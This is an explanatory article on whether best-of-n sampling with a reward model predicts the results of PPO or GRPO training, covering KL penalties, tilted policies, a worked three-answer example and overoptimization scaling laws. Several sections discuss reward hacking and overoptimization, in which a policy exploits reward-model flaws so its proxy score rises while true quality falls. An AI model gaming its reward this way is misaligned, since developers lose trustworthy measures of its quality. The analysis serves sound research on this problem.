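# Do best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning outcomes for the same reward model?

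## What are best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the language model itself, in many small steps, so that its answers score higher. In both cases, the language model that writes the answers is called the policy.

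Best-of-n takes much less computing than reinforcement learning, so developers choosing among several reward models often run best-of-n first and use the results to guess what training would give. It is hard to tell how good this guess is, partly because "predict" can mean several things here, and partly because many published correlations that seem to answer the question measure something else.

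### Reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the final layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. Then they train the model on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another language model has marked as better. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a set of 270,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, on another set of 80,000 pairs, and on the two sets combined.

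The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking by paired comparison, connects scores with preferences. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, the probability that the judge picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimizing the average over all pairs of

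loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so wrongly ranked pairs have the largest effect on the weights.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the result. Preference data therefore cannot fix the absolute level of a reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A raw score of 3.2 means nothing on its own and is not comparable with a 3.2 from another reward model.

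### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n samples n answers to a prompt from a policy, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so the next prompt gets n new answers from the same policy. To test a reward model this way, a developer uses it to select one answer to each problem in a set, then grades the selected answers as if they were the policy's only answers. Malik and colleagues used n = 16, and Stiennon and colleagues went up to 2,048.

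Best-of-n depends only on which answer scores highest, so any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the outcome unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues count this among its advantages. The n answers also need to differ from one another. Malik and colleagues tried several strong models as the source of answers but dropped them because too many of the 16 answers were already correct for the choice among them to give much information. They settled on Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available 8-billion-parameter model that has had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but no training on preferences.

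### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then answers the next batch, and the process repeats.

Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it started, into answers that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. The usual brake is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the trained policy's distribution of answers from the starting policy's. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximize for an answer y to a prompt x is

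R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the starting policy and β a coefficient that the developer sets. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence. With β = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' main runs, an answer that has become a hundred times more probable than it was at the start loses about 0.23 points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind in the reward model's training data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many developers now switch the penalty off when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. A learned reward model offers no such certainty.

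Proximal policy optimization (PPO) turns the score of a whole answer into a separate signal for each token (a word or piece of a word). It trains a second network, the value model, to estimate at every point in an answer how much reward is still to come, net of the KL penalty. A token's advantage is, roughly, the reward that followed minus that estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep the steps small, it also computes the ratio of a token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and it ignores any further gain once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push from that batch once it is 20% more probable. According to Lambert,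 it is common to take one to four gradient steps before the policy writes new answers.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the group supplies the standard of comparison. In the form that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give, the advantage of answer i is

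A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Four answers with scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 1.00, 1.00, 1.04 and 1.04 give the same advantages. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, as *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) states for its own use of GRPO. Clipping works as in PPO, and the KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss instead of a deduction from the reward.

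PPO and GRPO use more information from the reward model than best-of-n does. Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 3, and a second reward model gives them 1, 2 and 30. Best-of-n picks the same answer either way. Under GRPO, the middle answer's advantage drops from zero to −0.67, so the update pushes that answer's probability down instead of leaving it alone. Doubling every score makes no difference to best-of-n or GRPO, but in PPO it halves the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward. Training also changes the policy that produces the answers, so after thousands of updates the reward model may be scoring kinds of answers that never appeared in samples from the starting policy.

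### What each costs

Comparing reward models with best-of-n requires generating the policy's answers only once. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, instruction following and factual questions. Each of the 113 reward models they tested then only had to score the stored answers. Their benchmark, which also involves only scoring, took about 8 minutes to run for a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

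Reinforcement learning can't reuse answers across reward models in this way, because the answers depend on the reward model that shaped the policy, so every result needs its own run. It also needs a lot of hardware. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) lists four models that PPO has to load at once: the policy, the value model, the reward model and the reference copy for the KL penalty. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues made 17 PPO runs, each of which used 16 GPUs for two days, or 768 GPU-hours. One pass of training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours. PPO runs for all 113 reward models would have taken nearly 87,000 GPU-hours, while the entire project used 55,000.

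The 17 reward models were also not chosen at random from the 113. PPO is awkward to implement when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers, so Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share the policy's tokenizer. From these, they picked models with a range of base models, training data and benchmark scores.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) gives reasons other than compute for using best-of-n: PPO can be unstable, and best-of-n separates the quality of the reward model from the effects of the optimizer. This is a good argument for grading reward models with best-of-n, but it counts against using best-of-n to forecast reinforcement learning outcomes, because the optimizer's effects are part of what the developer wants to forecast.

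### Three things "predict" can mean

The most modest claim is that best-of-n and reinforcement learning rank a set of reward models in the same order. That is enough for a developer who only has to choose which reward model to train against. Researchers measure this kind of agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, or Pearson's, which compares the scores themselves and equals 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line.

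Even predicting the order of reinforcement learning results is difficult, for two reasons. First, when several training runs score close together, there is hardly an order to predict. Lambert reports that during the development of Olmo 3, an open model family, repeated runs of the same evaluation on the same model had standard deviations from 0.16 to 1.48 points, depending on the evaluation. He adds that the random seed of a training run can change the final model meaningfully, so two policies half a point apart may well swap places on a second attempt. Second, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model which ranks all answers correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

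Predicting how much a training run will improve a model requires more than a correlation between best-of-n and training results. Pearson's correlation stays the same if every training result is halved or raised by ten points, but a developer deciding whether a run is worth 768 GPU-hours needs to know whether it will add six points or half a point. To estimate a training score from a best-of-n score, they need a line fitted to earlier pairs of results from the same set-up. Subtracting one RewardBench 2 score from the other does not give the gain either, because the best-of-n scores average seven evaluations and the PPO scores average nine tasks from a different but overlapping suite.

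A third kind of prediction concerns when further optimization starts to do harm. Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward and the quality it is meant to measure the gold reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the gold falls. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models, which write out a judgment in words, had comparable accuracy on standard benchmarks, and each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward climbed steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following while the other's scores collapsed. A developer watching only the reward would have had no warning. The experiment compares benchmark accuracy, not best-of-n, with training results, but it shows the kind of decline such a forecast would have to catch. RewardBench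 2 is of little help here because it reports the best intermediate checkpoint for each PPO run, so a policy that peaked early and then got worse looks the same as one that never did.

Stiennon and colleagues gave an early reason for optimism that best-of-n results can predict reinforcement learning outcomes. When they compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward, human judges rated the two about equally good. But their reward model and policy both started from the supervised summarizer and were trained on the same Reddit posts, which is close to the most favourable case for such a prediction.

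### Which correlation

Many published figures that look relevant compare best-of-n scores with reward model benchmark scores, not with reinforcement learning outcomes. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers already labelled right or wrong, and a model's score is essentially the share of prompts on which it rates the right answer highest. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer among four. Its best-known correlation, 0.87, is between benchmark and best-of-n scores across 113 reward models. Neither score involves training a policy, so the correlation doesn't test whether best-of-n predicts reinforcement learning outcomes. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also reports a rank correlation between benchmark and best-of-n scores, using 20 reward models and 16 answers per prompt.

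*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.26 between its benchmark and best-of-n, and 0.37 between its benchmark and PPO. These figures are rough at best, because all the Spearman values it reports, for its own benchmark and two rivals, are multiples of 1/35, which is what a ranking of only six reward models would produce. Neither figure is the correlation between best-of-n and PPO.

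One also can't infer the correlation between best-of-n and training results from how well each correlates with a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.87 with best-of-n results and at, say, 0.5 with training results on the same reward models. The correlation between best-of-n and training results could then be anywhere from about 0.01, which is almost no correlation, to 0.86. (The limits are ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), where a and b are the two known correlations.)

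Testing whether best-of-n results predict reinforcement learning outcomes requires putting the same reward models through both procedures and comparing the results. RewardBench 2 does this for its 17 PPO runs, using Tulu 3 8B SFT both to generate the best-of-n answers and as the starting policy for every run. The three reward models with the highest best-of-n scores were among the poorer ones to train against.

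## What does each method do to a policy's answers?

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning start from the same policy and move probability toward answers that the reward model scores highly. They differ in how much probability they move and in which high-scoring answers gain the most. Exact formulas exist for both effects in idealized versions of the two methods.

### How best-of-n changes the probabilities

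For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and let F(r) be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score r or lower. An answer at the 90th percentile has F = 0.9. We assume for now that no two answers have the same score.

A sampled answer with score r wins if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability F(r)^(n−1). Any of the n samples could be the winner, so the probability of answer y under best-of-n is

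π_n(y) = n · F(r(y))^(n−1) · π₀(y)

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that, for continuous scores, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n · F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher. This is a fair approximation when the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. With n = 16, the factor is about 0.0005 for the median answer, about 3.3 for one at the 90th percentile and 16 for the highest-scoring answer. Only answers above the 83rd percentile become more likely, and no answer can become more than n times as likely.

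The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average of log(n · F^(n−1)) over the answers that best-of-n returns. That equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F. The winner's F is the largest of n numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/n. So

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 6.63 for n = 2,048, the largest n that Stiennon and colleagues tried. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. The formula doesn't depend on the policy or the reward model, so at n = 16 every reward model without ties moves the policy the same distance, whether its scores for a prompt differ by hundredths of a point or by tens of points.

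### The tilted policy

The KL-penalized objective of reinforcement learning also has an exact solution, which is easier to write with the inverse of the penalty coefficient. Call the coefficient λ (it was β in the PPO formula earlier) and let β from now on mean 1/λ. A large β is then a weak penalty. The solution is

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where Z, the sum of π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the tilted policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) lists its other names: physicists call it a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a softmax policy.

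The proof is short, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) sets it out in full. For any policy π, the definition of the tilted policy gives log(π/π_β) = log(π/π₀) − β · r + log Z. Averaging over π's answers, multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

average reward − λ · KL(π from π₀) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π from π_β)

The left side is what reinforcement learning tries to maximize. Only the last term on the right depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum.

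The factor exp(β · r) has no fixed upper limit, whereas best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. If two answers are initially equally likely and one scores a point higher, the tilted policy is e^β times as likely to produce the higher-scoring answer. Malik and colleagues used a λ of 0.05, which gives a β of 20 and a ratio of about 485 million to one.

### Order and size

The best-of-n factor n · F^(n−1) equals n · exp((n − 1) · log F). Best-of-n is therefore exactly a tilted policy, with β = n − 1 and log F(r) in place of the reward r. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2024) derives this result and includes a correction for answers that the policy is likely to repeat. With continuous scores, the correction is the same for every answer and drops out.

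F depends only on an answer's rank, while the tilted policy uses the raw score, so the two methods treat the best and worst answers very differently. Log F falls toward minus infinity for the lowest-ranked answers and levels off at zero for the highest-ranked ones. Sessa and colleagues write that the log F reward encourages a policy to avoid bad answers much more than to seek out the very best ones. They conjecture that this makes best-of-n less open to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

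For example, suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 moves the policy 1.84 nats, and the tilted policy moves the same distance when β is about 1.92. The average scores are then similar, at 1.77 standard deviations above the starting average under best-of-16 and 1.92 under the tilted policy. But answers that score at least 4 standard deviations above the starting average make up 0.05% of what best-of-16 returns and about 1.9% of what the tilted policy writes. If those scores are mistakes by the reward model, they affect nearly forty times as many of the tilted policy's answers.

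The two distributions match when log F(r) is a straight line in r, because best-of-n's substitute reward is then the original reward rescaled. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case of exact agreement for one-step outputs with continuous scores. In this case, the scores have a hard maximum, with most answers close to it and exponentially fewer at lower scores. A bell curve instead thins out toward high scores and has no maximum.

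Whether best-of-n or the tilted policy is better depends on what one wants to maximize. The tilted policy has the highest average score of any policy at its KL divergence. Gui and colleagues look at the win rate, which is the chance that an answer scores higher than one from the starting policy. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), or about 94% for n = 16, and they show that no policy at the same KL divergence beats it by as much as one percentage point. They prefer the win rate because people's choices between answers directly show only which one they like better. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the score difference, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and they point out that it isn't obvious when that model is correct.

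### Agreement for very long answers

There is a theoretical argument that the two methods should still end up close together. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) wanted to explain why best-of-n often matched or beat reinforcement learning in the reward gained at a given KL divergence. They used a slightly different form of the problem, in which reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward subject to a fixed limit on KL. The solution is again a tilted policy, with β set so that the policy's KL equals the limit.

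They start with a lemma. If a policy stays within the limit and its average reward is ε below the optimum, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is at most β · ε. So to show that best-of-n is close to the optimal policy, it is enough to show that it earns almost the same reward.

To do that, they assume that the language model is memoryless, meaning that it draws each of the m tokens in an answer independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each token. They let the number of samples grow exponentially with the length of the answer, n = exp(m · δ), where δ is the KL allowance per token. As m grows, the mix of tokens in the best-of-n answer approaches the mix that the tilted policy would produce. The rewards per token converge, and the KL divergence per token between the two policies goes to zero.

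This result is weaker than it may sound. With 300 tokens and an allowance of 0.1 nats per token, n would have to be about ten trillion. Dividing by m also makes large differences look small. A difference of 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens is 3 nats in total, which is more than best-of-16 moves the policy. And a real reward model doesn't add up independent token scores. In a mathematics problem, one wrong digit at the end can make the whole answer worthless.

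Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove the first assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, so the text is a Markov chain. The reward is a sum over neighbouring states. They obtain the same limit, again with n growing exponentially. This brings the theory closer to how language models write, but the reward still has to break down into local pieces. That excludes a reward model that judges whether an entire argument holds together, though they note that some rewards, such as penalties for repetition, do have this form.

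Yang and colleagues also ran small numerical checks without long sequences. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimal policy stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. However, the random rewards may make the agreement unusually close. Each reward is the logarithm of a probability. If one gets those probabilities by drawing numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and rescaling them to add up to 1, the rewards have almost exactly the shape for which Balasundaram and Rameshwar later proved perfect agreement. A learned reward model's scores need not have that shape.

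### When the KL formula is wrong

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n assumes that every sample is a new answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a policy that gives one of two answers with equal probability. With any number of samples, best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting policy. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

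For a finite set of answers with different scores, they give the exact probability of each one:

π_n(y) = F(r(y))^n − F⁻(r(y))^n

where F⁻(r) is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score strictly below r. The first term is the probability that all n samples score no higher than y. Subtracting the second removes the cases in which they all score lower, leaving the cases in which y is the best sample.

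The formula's error depends on how often the policy repeats an answer. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and no answer more likely than one in ten thousand, that is less than 0.05 nats. The error becomes large when the highest-scoring answer is so common that n samples will probably contain it several times. Beirami and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemma 9B model on a handful of prompts. For prompts with little variety in the answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula already substantially overstated the KL at around 20 samples.

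So the formula is usually reliable for long essays or programs but unreliable for short factual answers. This affects comparisons with reinforcement learning because researchers often use the formula to place the two methods on the same KL axis. When it overstates the KL divergence, best-of-n looks less efficient than it is.

### A three-answer example

Whether a method uses the order or the size of the rewards can change which reward model gives better results. Suppose a policy gives only three answers to a prompt. Answer A is common and ordinary, B is less common and better, and C is rare and bad.

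| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Score from reward model 1 | Score from reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

Reward model 1 correctly scores B above A but gives the highest score to C, the worst answer. Reward model 2 correctly gives C a low score but scores A and B equally, and best-of-n breaks those ties at random. The starting policy has an expected true value of 0.06.

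Reward model 1 looks much better on ordinary comparisons. Given two different answers from the starting policy, it picks the truly better one 89% of the time, compared with 55% for reward model 2, counting each tie as half right.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected true value | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, model 1 | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% | 0.22 | 1.44 |
| Best-of-16, model 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
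| Best-of-32, model 1 | 3.4% | 69.1% | 27.5% | −0.13 | 2.21 |
| Tilted, β = 5, model 1 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | −2.76 | 4.22 |
| Tilted, β = 5, model 2 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The best-of-16 figures for model 1 come from the exact formula. The probability that all 16 samples are A is 0.90^16, or 0.185. The probability that they are all A or B is 0.99^16, or 0.851, so B wins with probability 0.851 − 0.185 = 0.666. C wins with the remaining probability, 0.149. The expected true value is 0.666 − 3 × 0.149, or about 0.22, which is better than model 2's 0.09.

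With reward model 1 and β = 5, the tilted policy multiplies the starting probabilities of A, B and C by 1, e⁵ (about 148) and e¹⁰ (about 22,026). The probability of C rises from 1% to 94%, and the expected true value falls to −2.76. With reward model 2, the expected true value is still 0.09. A developer who used best-of-16 to choose between the two models would have chosen model 1, which gives the much worse tilted policy.

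Part of the difference is that the tilted policy has moved further. Best-of-n also does badly with model 1 when n is large enough. Its expected true value with model 1 peaks at about 0.27 for n = 10, drops below its value with model 2 at n = 23 and is negative from n = 27. A developer who had also tried best-of-32, which gives −0.13 with model 1, would have seen model 2 come out ahead.

But distance is only part of the explanation. With β = 2.357, the tilted policy for model 1 is 1.44 nats from the start, the same as best-of-16, but its expected true value is −0.81 because C makes up 38% of its answers, compared with 15% for best-of-16. Best-of-16 roughly doubles the odds of C against B, since B is already at the 99th percentile and C ranks only just above it. The tilted policy multiplies those odds by e^β, about 10.6 even at this milder setting. With the tilted policy, model 2 comes out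 ahead at every β above zero.

The example also shows that the KL formula can greatly overstate the divergence. It gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16 with either reward model, but the true values are 1.44 for model 1 and 0.01 for model 2. Model 2's value is so low because its ties mean that best-of-n does little except filter out C.

The example uses invented numbers and a tiny setting, so it can't show how often such reversals happen. It does show the kind of reward model that produces them, which scores common answers correctly but gives a rare one a badly wrong score.

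### From the tilted policy to a trained one

All of these comparisons assume that reinforcement learning reaches the tilted policy. For a language model, nobody can compute that policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that developers instead rely on step-by-step algorithms such as PPO.

The network may not be able to represent the tilted policy, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt and training can't set the probability of each answer separately. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses the identity behind the tilted policy to show that, among the policies the network can represent, the one with the highest penalized reward has the smallest KL divergence from itself to the tilted policy.

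A run can also stop well short of the tilted policy. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures this shortfall with the same relation, in which the penalized reward is below its maximum by λ times the KL divergence from the trained policy to the tilted one. With λ = 0.05, a policy 10 nats away from the tilted policy would be only half a point below the maximum. A nearly flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the policy has reached the tilted policy.

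Training length matters too. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) models each update as an attempt to tilt the current policy slightly, by a factor exp(η · r), and tracks the KL error of each update. If every update were exact and nothing pulled the policy back toward its starting point, T updates would produce the tilted policy with β = η · T, so training longer would have the same effect as weakening the penalty. Best-of-n compounds similarly. Sessa and colleagues point out that applying best-of-n twice is the same as applying best-of-n² once to the original policy.

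Real updates use samples, so the algorithm can't reinforce an answer that is never sampled. In the three-answer example, 85% of groups of 16 samples from the starting policy contain no C. PPO also tends to concentrate on some kinds of high-scoring answers and drop others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to detect this by estimating the KL divergence in both directions between a trained policy and its tilted target.

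These departures from the theory can help as well as hurt. If a developer trains against reward model 1 with β = 5 and the policy never samples C, the optimum over the remaining two answers is about 94% B, with an expected true value of 0.94 instead of −2.76. Reward model 1 would then be the better choice, as best-of-16 had suggested. A language model has vastly more than three possible answers, and it is hard to know which of the reward model's errors will come up in a run without doing the run.

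## Do gains and losses follow the same course as optimization goes further?

In the three-answer example, best-of-n with the flawed reward model did well at n = 10 and badly at n = 32, so a comparison at a single n can be misleading. A full curve would be more useful because it would show how the real quality of the answers changes as n grows or training continues, and where it starts to fall. A smooth curve needs a very large number of judgments, which are too expensive to collect from humans, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges.

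### The experiment

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the researchers labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against the proxies, separately with best-of-n and with PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and the gold score. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

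One pool of N answers gives the expected gold score for every n up to N, without new samples for each n. If the pool is sorted by proxy score, the ith answer from the bottom has the highest proxy score in a random draw of n answers with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's gold score by this probability and summing gives the expected gold score for that n.

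For a single prompt, the gold score fluctuates as optimization increases. Gao and colleagues show which answers a proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, it selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90, up from 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score follows a smooth curve under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, rising to a peak and then falling.

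### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Normally distributed scores show why this is a natural unit. If the scores for a prompt have standard deviation σ, the tilted policy's average score is exactly √2 · σ · d above the starting average, and best-of-n comes slightly below that. Proxy scores in the experiment did rise roughly in a straight line with d. Gold scores bent away from the line, and the researchers fitted a different formula for each method:

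best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the one in the tilted policy.

In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold reward gained per unit of distance at the start, and β controls how quickly that gain shrinks. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (round numbers, not fitted values), the peak would come at 4 nats, or n of about 150.

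In the reinforcement learning formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Here α is the gold gain at d = 1, since log 1 = 0, and not a slope. The slope is infinite at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably fails near that point. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the problem, but they found that this version extrapolated substantially worse.

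The best-of-n formula passed a strong test. It was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when best-of-n was run up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula was fitted to the early part of each curve and checked against the rest. This is a weaker test because the later data had already been seen when the formula was chosen.

They interpret the coefficients through two ways in which a proxy can go wrong. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and the expected gold gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

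variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the gold score and the noise in the proxy score have equal variance, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" therefore attributes the gap between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise. It attributes β mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the patterns the model learned stop holding. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps.

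Both best-of-n coefficients, α and β, change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters in the reward model. In reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every size and only β needed to change. Under both methods, β gets smaller as the reward model grows, so larger reward models can be optimized further before the true reward falls.

If α is the same for all reward model sizes, the reinforcement learning curves all pass through one point at d = 1 and then spread out. The gap between two reward models is the difference between their β values times d · log d. This matters for forecasting because a small reward model may give results about as good as a much larger one early in training, with the difference appearing only later.

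Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

### Which axis makes the methods comparable?

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its gains and to start losing them. A developer therefore can't predict the result of training by converting n into KL and reading it off the best-of-n curve. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, while the KL of PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

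Changes that affect neither reward also add to the KL. Suppose a policy starts one answer in a thousand with a certain stock phrase, and training makes it do so every time. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than the KL for best-of-1,000, even though the answers may be no better or worse. In theory, the tilted policy gets the highest average reward available at its KL, so the excess KL comes from how PPO changes the policy, not from a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

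The curves look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. But reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, so it needs a bigger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score. Later it reaches a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. A developer who used the best-of-n curve to predict training would therefore overestimate the gold score early on and underestimate its peak.

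Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not bring its results closer to those of best-of-n. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score. Its effect resembled stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their PPO settings.

These results support using best-of-n to rank reward models of very different sizes, since larger ones did better under both methods. They don't show that it can rank reward models of the same size trained on different data, which people more often have to choose between. They also don't provide a way to calculate the reinforcement learning coefficients from the best-of-n ones, so best-of-n can't predict the gold reward after training or when to stop. The setting favoured agreement, because the policy and the reward models were all GPT-3 models and the proxies had learned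 from the policy's own answers.

### How far each method goes

Two later projects each used the same reward models for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preference data at Google in *Helping or Herding?*. The table uses the KL formula to show how far best-of-n moves the policy at the largest n in each project.

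| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | RewardBench 2 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.8 | Eisenstein and colleagues |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | Gao and colleagues, to choose the formula |
| 2,048 | 6.6 | 2.6 | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 12,500 | 8.4 | 2.9 | Coste and colleagues |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | Gao and colleagues, to test the formula |

Going from 16 samples to 60,000 takes 3,750 times as much compute but increases d by a factor of only 2.3. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which is close to the compute needed for one RewardBench 2 training run.

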